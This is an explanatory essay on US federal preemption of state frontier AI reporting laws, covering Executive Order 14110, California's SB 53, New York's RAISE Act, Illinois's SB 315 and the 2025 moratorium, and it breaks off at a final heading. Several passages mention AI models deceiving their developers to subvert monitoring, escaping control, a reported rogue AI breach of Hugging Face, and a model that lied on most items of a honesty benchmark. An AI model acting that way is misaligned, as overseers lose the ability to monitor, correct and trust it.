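# Federal Preemption of State Frontier AI Laws and What Government Would Still Know

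## Preemption, and how governments learn about frontier AI

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. Federal statutes on drugs, banks, airlines, car safety and tobacco all displace some state law. Since 2025, preemption has also been central to the dispute over who may regulate artificial intelligence in the United States.

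That dispute also affects what governments know about frontier AI. From January 2024, an executive order by President Biden required AI companies to report to the federal government on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order a year later. Since then, the main legal duties to report have come from the states, starting with California, whose Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Meanwhile, Congress and the White House have tried to displace state AI laws, beginning with a proposed ten-year moratorium in 2025. If they succeed and no federal duty replaces the state ones, public authorities will depend mostly on what developers choose to tell them.

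### What outsiders can see of a frontier model

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that takes large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can be used in many different applications. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models. "Most capable" is hard to write into a statute, so American lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. In the state laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

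Training means running data through the model on a large cluster of specialized chips, often for weeks or months, while software adjusts the billions of numbers (the weights) that determine its output. The company then tests the model, and its staff may use it internally, for example for AI research. They can do this for a long time before release, and the company does not have to release the model. Outsiders cannot try the model until it is released. They can see that a data center exists, but they cannot tell from the building whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers of an old one.

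The gap matters because a model has its abilities before the public can use it. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave only restricted access to a model called Mythos. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. Whatever the exact number, Anthropic's staff had access to that capability before anyone outside the company could examine it.

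Developers publish uneven information even about the models they release. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry, including data acquisition, safety and security practices, pre-deployment testing and downstream effects. They recommend a "trust but verify" approach that would require developers to publish information and would protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models. Their finding concerns what the public knows, and a government can learn more if it has the developer's cooperation or a law that requires disclosure.

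### How federal law displaces state law

*Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, divides preemption into express and implied, and implied preemption into field and conflict preemption.

Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation says that it displaces state law. Under the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, no state may make a law "related to" an airline's prices, routes or services. The Supreme Court held that the Act displaced guidelines that states had tried to enforce on how airlines advertise fares. Congress had largely deregulated domestic air travel and did not want the states to regulate it again, so the clause took power from the states without creating an equivalent federal rule. A preemption clause for AI could likewise remove a state reporting duty without creating a federal one, because the doctrine does not require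 Congress to replace the state laws it displaces.

How much state law a preemption clause displaces depends heavily on its wording. A clause covering state laws "related to" a subject is broad. The federal railroad safety statute is narrower, displacing state rules only once a federal rule is "covering" the same subject. The Court therefore rejected state claims that a train had been going too fast, because federal speed limits dealt with speed, but allowed claims about inadequate warning devices at a crossing. A clause against state requirements "in addition to, or different than" federal ones restricts states more, because it applies even where a company could easily obey both. A state could probably keep requiring an incident report that no federal rule dealt with under a "covering" clause, but would lose that report under an "in addition to" clause.

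Field preemption occurs when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer Congress left no room for the states. The classic case, *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), concerned a reporting duty. Pennsylvania required foreign nationals to register with the state, pay a fee and carry a card, and federal law also required them to register with the federal government. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the state's requirements, even though the state register only supplemented the federal one. The Court has since warned against inferring field preemption just because federal rules are detailed.

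Conflict preemption has two branches. The first applies when nobody can comply with both laws. The Court's example is a federal ban on selling avocados with more than 7% oil alongside a state ban on selling those with less than 8%. The second applies when a state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court blocked a state lawsuit over a car without a driver's airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have called for an end to this second branch, though as of 2023 this was a minority view.

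Implied preemption looks like a weak basis for challenging state laws on AI reporting. A developer can report to both the federal government and California, so it is hard to argue that complying with both is impossible. The other implied preemption arguments require a federal scheme that the state law intrudes on or obstructs. An express preemption clause is more realistic, but Congress may use one only to regulate private parties, not to give orders to state governments. The Supreme Court therefore asks whether the clause is best read as giving private actors a right or imposing a restriction on them. The clause preempting state regulation of airlines passes this test because it gives airlines a federal right to operate free of state interference. Courts have also sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety unless it says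 so clearly. They have applied this presumption inconsistently, and since a 2016 decision several federal appeals courts have stopped applying it to express clauses.

### Why an executive order cannot void a state law

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It can announce policy and direct officials to act, but it is not a statute. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) concludes that a president generally cannot preempt state law by executive order, and notes that Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws did not claim to. An executive order also does not create a right to sue. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the Justice Department must base any suit against a state AI law on a federal statute or the Constitution.

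Congress can displace state law by statute, and a federal agency can do it by regulation, as in the airbag case, where state law conflicted with a Department of Transportation standard. But the agency's power has to come from Congress. Tech Policy Press' *Why Trump's AI EO Will Be DOA in Court* gives the example of Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, which lets doctors prescribe lethal drugs to competent adults with incurable diseases. The Justice Department tried to stop the practice with an interpretive rule on controlled substances. In 2006 the Supreme Court rejected the rule because Congress had not given the attorney general that authority.

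Likewise, a president's order can compel a private developer to report information only if a statute already lets the government ask for it. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". It defined this as a broad, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating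 powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if the finished product had safeguards.

Companies had to report, on an ongoing basis:

- current and planned training, and the physical and cyber protections around it;
- who owned and who held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

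Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order applied the duties to any model trained using more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. A cluster counted if it sat in one data center, had fast enough internal networking and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. The training thresholds are total operations, while the cluster threshold is a speed; CSIS mistakenly describes the training threshold as operations "per second". A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a month or so is more realistic.

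Computing power is a crude proxy for danger, since better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing. But a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds of this sort "often imperfect but necessary" and want governments to be able to revise them. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to keep its thresholds up to date. The order is no longer in force, but CSIS traces the high training thresholds in state bills to the number it set.

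Commerce acted through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls and surveys of the defense industry. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory one-time survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) explains that under the rules at the time, nobody had to answer until the bureau issued a survey.

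The bureau proposed to change that in September 2024. Its draft rule, in the Federal Register (2024), would have made companies over the thresholds notify it every quarter of any large training run or cluster they planned in the six months after the notice was due. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing. The draft also broadened the definition of a cluster by dropping the requirement that all the machines be in one data center. The bureau estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all companies, which is small for firms of that size.

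None of this took effect. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 along with 77 other executive actions. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), the text sent to Congress, also directed two senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as proposed and not finalized. The revocation left the Defense Production Act itself unchanged but ended the instruction to use it for AI, which one president could withdraw as easily as another had given it.

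### Five questions about what a government learns

"Frontier developers must report to the government" can mean very different things. What a public authority learns about frontier development, or its visibility, depends on whom the developer tells, whether the law compels it to report, when it must report (during training, internal use, release or after an incident), whether anyone checks the information, and who else may see it. Executive Order 14110 did well on some of these points and badly on others.

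Developers had to report to one federal bureau under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. CAISI, the Commerce Department center that now tests models under voluntary agreements, can require much less. But the bureau had to tie each question to national defense. It argued, for example, that it needed safety test results because the military could not rely on products containing unpredictable models. That argument is reasonable for weapons and intelligence systems but weaker as a basis for general oversight of AI safety, and a company could have challenged it in court on those grounds.

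The order was strong at the beginning of a model's life because the reporting duty began with the plan to train, so a company could not avoid it by keeping the finished model to itself. Companies had to report who held the weights and how they were guarded, but not how their own staff used the model. The draft rule had an open category for other information on safety and national security, which would have let the bureau ask about internal use. Neither the order nor the draft rule required companies to report accidents when they happened, even though the definition of a covered model mentioned systems that could escape human control.

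The order and the draft rule provided for little checking of companies' reports. Companies reported their own red-team results, and until NIST, the government's standards agency, issued guidance, they reported whatever tests they had happened to run on four dangers: biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Under the draft rule, the bureau could have returned an incomplete answer for correction within 14 days and asked follow-up questions with seven days to reply. Those steps would have caught gaps, but not necessarily false or flattering answers. The statute allowed inspections, but neither the order nor the draft rule set any up or called for an outside auditor.

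Hardly anyone else could see the results. The Act forbids the government to publish or disclose what companies submit unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense, so state officials, researchers and the public had no right to see it. In September 2024, more than seven months after the survey went out, the bureau publicly estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds. It added that the computing threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use, so zero may have been a serious possibility. The bureau may also have been unwilling to give a more precise figure.

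## What California, New York and Illinois require developers to report

California's SB 53 followed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener wrote to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and convened the working group that produced the report by Bommasani and colleagues. Wiener wrote SB 53 to put that report's recommendations into law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, lists the concessions legislators then made to meet objections, including dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

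The final text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), makes a company a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The company is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers. Starting training does not itself trigger a report, and SB 53 has no equivalent of Executive Order 14110's requirement that companies tell the government about planned training.

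Nearly all of the law's requirements depend on its definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere and from lawful activity of the federal government.

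### What developers must publish

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The law lists ten topics the framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The framework must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

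The law lets the company decide what to do about each of these topics. According to the committee's analysis, developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company could apparently set a very high threshold for danger and still comply. But it violates the law if it breaks its own framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about compliance, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

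A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Smaller developers have to include only contact details, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. They can put this information in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model.

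Release means making the model available to a third party for use, so a release to a few customers counts. A model is not released if only the company's own staff use it, however extensively, or if outsiders get access mainly to help develop or evaluate it.

Companies may also black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The act gives no state office a right to ask for it, though the attorney general could presumably get it in a lawsuit.

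### Incident reports

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, large or small, to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. Cal OES coordinates the state's response to disasters, and the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out that the law suddenly made it an important body for governing frontier AI. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which could be the police rather than Cal OES.

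The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

How much Cal OES learns depends on what counts as an incident. The definition covers:

- "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it "results in death or bodily injury";
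- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

This is a narrow list. If a foreign government stole the weights of the most capable model in California, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it led to an injury. If a model escaped its developer's control and broke into another company's servers, the developer would have to report the break-in only if it injured someone, caused catastrophic harm, or involved the model deceiving the developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue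 AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's 2026 case, the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face.

Legislators deliberately kept the reporting requirement narrow. According to the committee's analysis, amendments made several kinds of incident reportable only if they cause harm. Developers have to report a near miss only under the deception clause, and only if they notice the deception and judge that it raised the risk of catastrophe.

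The act requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but its fines apply only to large ones, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could have to pay it.

### Internal use

Under SB 53, every three months a large developer must send Cal OES a confidential "summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its internal use of frontier models. The developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" if it informs Cal OES in writing. If a company uses a model only for its own research, this summary may be the only notice about the model that it must give any American authority.

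The summary that Cal OES receives may not contain much, because the law does not specify what goes into it. The company need not name the models, describe what its staff use them for or give their test results. Because the law refers to "any" assessment, a company that has made none may have nothing to send, although that would be hard to reconcile with its framework, which must explain how it assesses internal use. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but the final version requires confidential summaries instead.

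Cal OES is also the only office sure to see the internal-use summaries, and it must restrict them to staff with "a specific need to know". The act lets Cal OES and the attorney general pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or security. It does not list the summaries among the reports they may pass on. It does not expressly forbid sharing them either, but a cautious official could easily conclude that they should not be shared outside the office.

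### Whistleblowers, and what the public can see

SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to inspect developers, so employees are the agency's best chance of learning what a company would rather not report. A frontier developer may not prevent or punish disclosures by a "covered employee" to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

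California's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without that role who finds a problem has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of violations. Legislators removed contractors from the new protections, which could affect safety testing because companies give some of it to outside firms.

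The public has no right to see incident reports, internal-use summaries or whistleblower reports, because the act exempts all of them from the California Public Records Act. Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Neither report has to cover internal use. Because there are so few large developers, officials may have to keep the reports vague to prevent readers from guessing which company is involved.

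### Accepting a federal standard instead

SB 53 lets Cal OES accept federal incident reporting in place of its own. It may designate, by regulation, a federal law, rule or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and which aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and California treats it as complying with the state's incident-reporting section. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it violates state law, even if the standard comes from federal guidance, which is not normally binding.

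The federal standard does not have to require any reports to California, so the state could stop receiving incident reports directly even though its law would still be in force. The clause does not affect frameworks, transparency reports or internal-use summaries, which a different section covers.

This arrangement differs from preemption mainly in that Cal OES decides, rather than Congress. Cal OES chooses whether to designate a federal standard, and must withdraw the designation if the standard stops qualifying. SB 53 also provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. The act itself preempts city and county rules, adopted since the start of 2025, on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

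### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) became law in December 2025, but legislators soon replaced its text with one modeled closely on SB 53. The new version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), on July 6, 2026. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

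All three laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. All three allow 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They differ as follows:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
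| Who receives incident reports | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management and homeland security agency, and the attorney general |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or as the developer sets | Every three months, or as the office agrees | Every three months, or another schedule, apparently with the agency's agreement |
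| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly |
| Specific whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| First yearly report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Illinois's enacted text delays only frameworks and audits until 2028. It sets no later date for transparency reports, incident reports or internal-use summaries, so those duties seem to begin when the law takes effect in 2027. A large developer's transparency report would then have to summarize assessments under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though in practice the same companies already need a framework in California. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which the law firm wrote before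 the governor signed the bill, gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date but puts both transparency reports and audits in 2028.

New York's law is weaker than California's in that it lacks whistleblower protections, which CSIS found in most of the frontier AI rules it compared. But New York will probably learn more in other ways. Its office may pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies, which neither California nor Illinois expressly allows. It can also write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident. A developer that opts to follow a federal incident-reporting standard must send each report to New York and the federal government at the same time.

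In Illinois, by contrast, a developer that meets a designated federal standard counts as complying with the whole act, not just its incident-reporting section. But the federal standard must also require independent audits comparable to those Illinois requires, so a federal law that copied SB 53 would not qualify, because SB 53 has no comparable audit requirement.

New York and Illinois will also require each large developer to file a statement giving its name, its offices in the state, its main owners and people to contact. Both states will publish lists of the companies that have filed. California has no such register. The filings will show which companies consider themselves covered, but not what models they are training.

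### How alike the three laws are

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share one core template. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the template as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws cover any developer whose models are available to users in those states, which includes practically every major frontier developer worldwide.

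Levi and colleagues nonetheless see the Illinois law as part of an "emerging patchwork", which is a common argument for preemption. That argument looks fairly weak so far for frontier reporting. A developer faces three sets of officials and two incident deadlines, but it can meet the shorter deadline everywhere and send much the same documents to each state. The burden could grow if New York uses its power to ask for more, or if other states depart from the template. It will also fall on more companies as more models cross the computing threshold. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

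Because the three states' laws regulate the same companies in nearly the same words, Congress could displace all of them with one short clause. New York's and Illinois's laws would be no more likely to survive than California's.

### The first year in California

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but there is little official information about what it has produced. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, which links to its reporting portal, gives no count of reports, and the first yearly report is not due until January 2027. A count of zero would not be surprising, because the law defines an incident so narrowly.

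The documents that companies must publish have given outsiders more to scrutinize. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to operate independently over long periods), and that this model lacked it. Fortune (2026) reported that the company conceded its framework's wording was "ambiguous".

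The Midas Project made a broader complaint in September, alleging that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet the law's requirements. In it, the company committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three, with safeguards to match, in each of its four risk categories: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

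OpenAI did publish evaluations of these models under the older Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices align with specific regulatory requirements.

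That reply might work for cyber risk, where OpenAI has published an assessment that serves much the same purpose. It seems less convincing for loss of control. If OpenAI assessed that risk under its new framework, the law required it to summarize the assessment in its transparency report. If it didn't assess the risk, it seems to have broken its own commitment. A court might read the framework more generously, but only the attorney general can bring the case.

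The episode shows one advantage of the law, which is that a small nonprofit could find a gap by comparing two public documents. Nobody outside Cal OES could make the same check on internal use, because those summaries are secret. The law also gives developers an incentive to write vague frameworks. OpenAI is open to this complaint because it made a specific promise, and a company with a vaguer framework would have less to answer for.

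xAI has also interpreted its commitments flexibly. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how xAI adopted a framework in August 2025 that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the threshold did not apply to coding models. The release did not violate SB 53, which was not yet law. Today the same release could lead to a fine if xAI had kept the threshold in its framework.

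### Self-assessment and "trust but verify"

Under all these duties, the developer decides what counts as dangerous, runs or commissions the tests, and writes the summary. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considers this a reason not to make SB 53 the national standard. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The OpenAI complaints fit that prediction, since both came from a watchdog and reached the public through the press.

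Defenders of the law mostly accept that it is limited, and argue that disclosure should come first. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Brookings likewise presents SB 53 as a way to build evidence for later regulation. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues from a free-market perspective that disclosure leaves companies room to experiment, while fixed technical rules or approval before release would not.

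*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest defense of SB 53. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Because developers have most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the results. The report says this approach also "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". The defense comes partly from people close to the law. Singer helped lead the California report that introduced the idea, and one of the other writers has since joined Cal OES and another Anthropic.

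Singer and colleagues' argument for trusting developers to design safety practices is reasonable. Legislators could not have written good tests for loss of control in 2025, and any they did write would probably be out of date by now. The argument is much weaker on verification, where SB 53 has large gaps for a law meant to produce evidence. Cal OES must review the incident reports it receives, but the law gives it no authority to inspect a company, test a model or demand the assessment behind a summary. The attorney general can sue over a false statement, but first has to suspect that it is false. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to make sure that developers report enough about serious incidents.

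Some of these requirements may change. In August 2026, OpenAI called for amendments to expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), and Newsom has since ordered state agencies to prepare tougher safety plans.

Illinois has gone furthest toward verification. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

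An auditor with that access could have settled the question about OpenAI's missing risk tiers. But the audit covers only compliance with the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor does not have to test any model or judge whether the company's danger thresholds are sensible, so a developer could pass by setting weak thresholds and meeting them.

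## The 2025 moratorium that failed in the Senate

Congress first tried to stop state AI laws before California or New York had enacted one on frontier models. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. AEI credits the idea to Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, who opposed the ban, wrote in Tech Policy Press that it seemed "largely motivated" by state bills on biased decision-making software and by SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed.

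The House passed the package on May 22, 215 to 214. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, its drafters had made two late changes to the moratorium, limiting it to AI "entered into interstate commerce" and exempting state laws with criminal penalties. Both changes would have mattered for frontier reporting.

### What the House text banned

The moratorium was part of section 43201 of the U.S. House's *HR 1*. For ten years after enactment, it would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws, and companies could have followed them voluntarily.

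A state could enforce an AI law during those ten years if it met three conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline licensing, reporting and similar procedures in a way that helped people adopt AI.
- It imposed no "substantive design, performance, data-handling, documentation" or other requirement on AI, unless the requirement came from federal law or from a general law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way.
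- Any fee or bond was reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

A state could also enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty.

The word "documentation" appeared in a condition for an exemption, and the bill contained no list of forbidden requirements. The ban's operative words were "otherwise regulating". *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide by two supporters (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), presents the three conditions as separate exemptions, but the bill joins them with "and". If each were enough alone, any law that charged no fee would have escaped the ban, which can't be what the drafters meant. A law that required developers to report would have failed the first condition, since its purpose is not to help people adopt AI.

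### Whether a bare reporting duty counted

If a state law only required developers to tell an agency about their models, the state's best argument against preemption would have been that the law regulates the company, not the model. Frazier and Thierer concede that the bill did not define "regulating" and that courts might have read an ambiguous clause narrowly under the presumption against preemption.

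The exemptions, however, suggest that the ban covered ordinary reporting rules, since Congress would otherwise have had little reason to protect laws that streamline "reporting procedures." Frazier and Thierer thought it likely that the moratorium covered state documentation standards for AI, and they gave the RAISE Act's "bespoke reporting requirements" as an example of what Congress should prevent. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, read the moratorium the same way. Her *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* listed, among the laws it would block, a California law that only requires developers to publish information about their training data. Because both sides agreed, a court would probably have held that a bare reporting duty was unenforceable too.

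The two late changes may have left gaps, though. A model that a company has built but not released has arguably not "entered into interstate commerce", so California might have tried to keep a reporting duty for internal use. The developer could have answered that its staff and data centers are in several states. I am not confident which argument would have won, and the states would have had to litigate to find out.

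The criminal exemption was a clearer way around the ban. Under the House text, a state could have made it a crime to withhold a report and enforced that provision. That would have been odd, because states could have kept a reporting duty only by punishing violations more harshly.

### The Senate's version

The Senate could pass the package by a simple majority because it was a budget reconciliation bill. But the Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions from such bills if they have no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one, unless 60 senators waive the rule. A nationwide ban on enforcing state AI laws was clearly vulnerable to a challenge under that rule. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, attached the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for internet connections in underserved areas.

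The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank that opposed the moratorium, followed the drafts through June. The committee first wrote the ban into the broadband statute in a form that looked unlikely to survive the Byrd rule. On June 25 it renamed the ban a "temporary pause", added $500 million in funding and tied the pause more closely to that money. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rule, accepted this version but reportedly asked for another rewrite a day later. A new draft followed on June 27.

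Cruz's committee called the pause "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states" in a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs BEAD, said the same bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because if the pause had been voluntary, California could have turned down its share of $500 million and kept regulating.

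The legal analysis in *The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) suggests that refusing would have been riskier than Cruz implied. A state that took any of the new money and then broke the pause, even by accident, could have lost all its earlier BEAD funding as well. A state that took none could still have faced the condition if the Commerce Department withdrew its earlier award for another reason, such as poor performance, and then offered the money again.

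Companies could probably have enforced the moratorium themselves. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, explain that a company could have asked a federal court for a ruling before a state sued it, or raised the moratorium as a defense afterward. A developer facing a fine for hiding an incident could have tried to have the case thrown out, even if federal officials had no interest in helping.

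### The five-year deal and the vote

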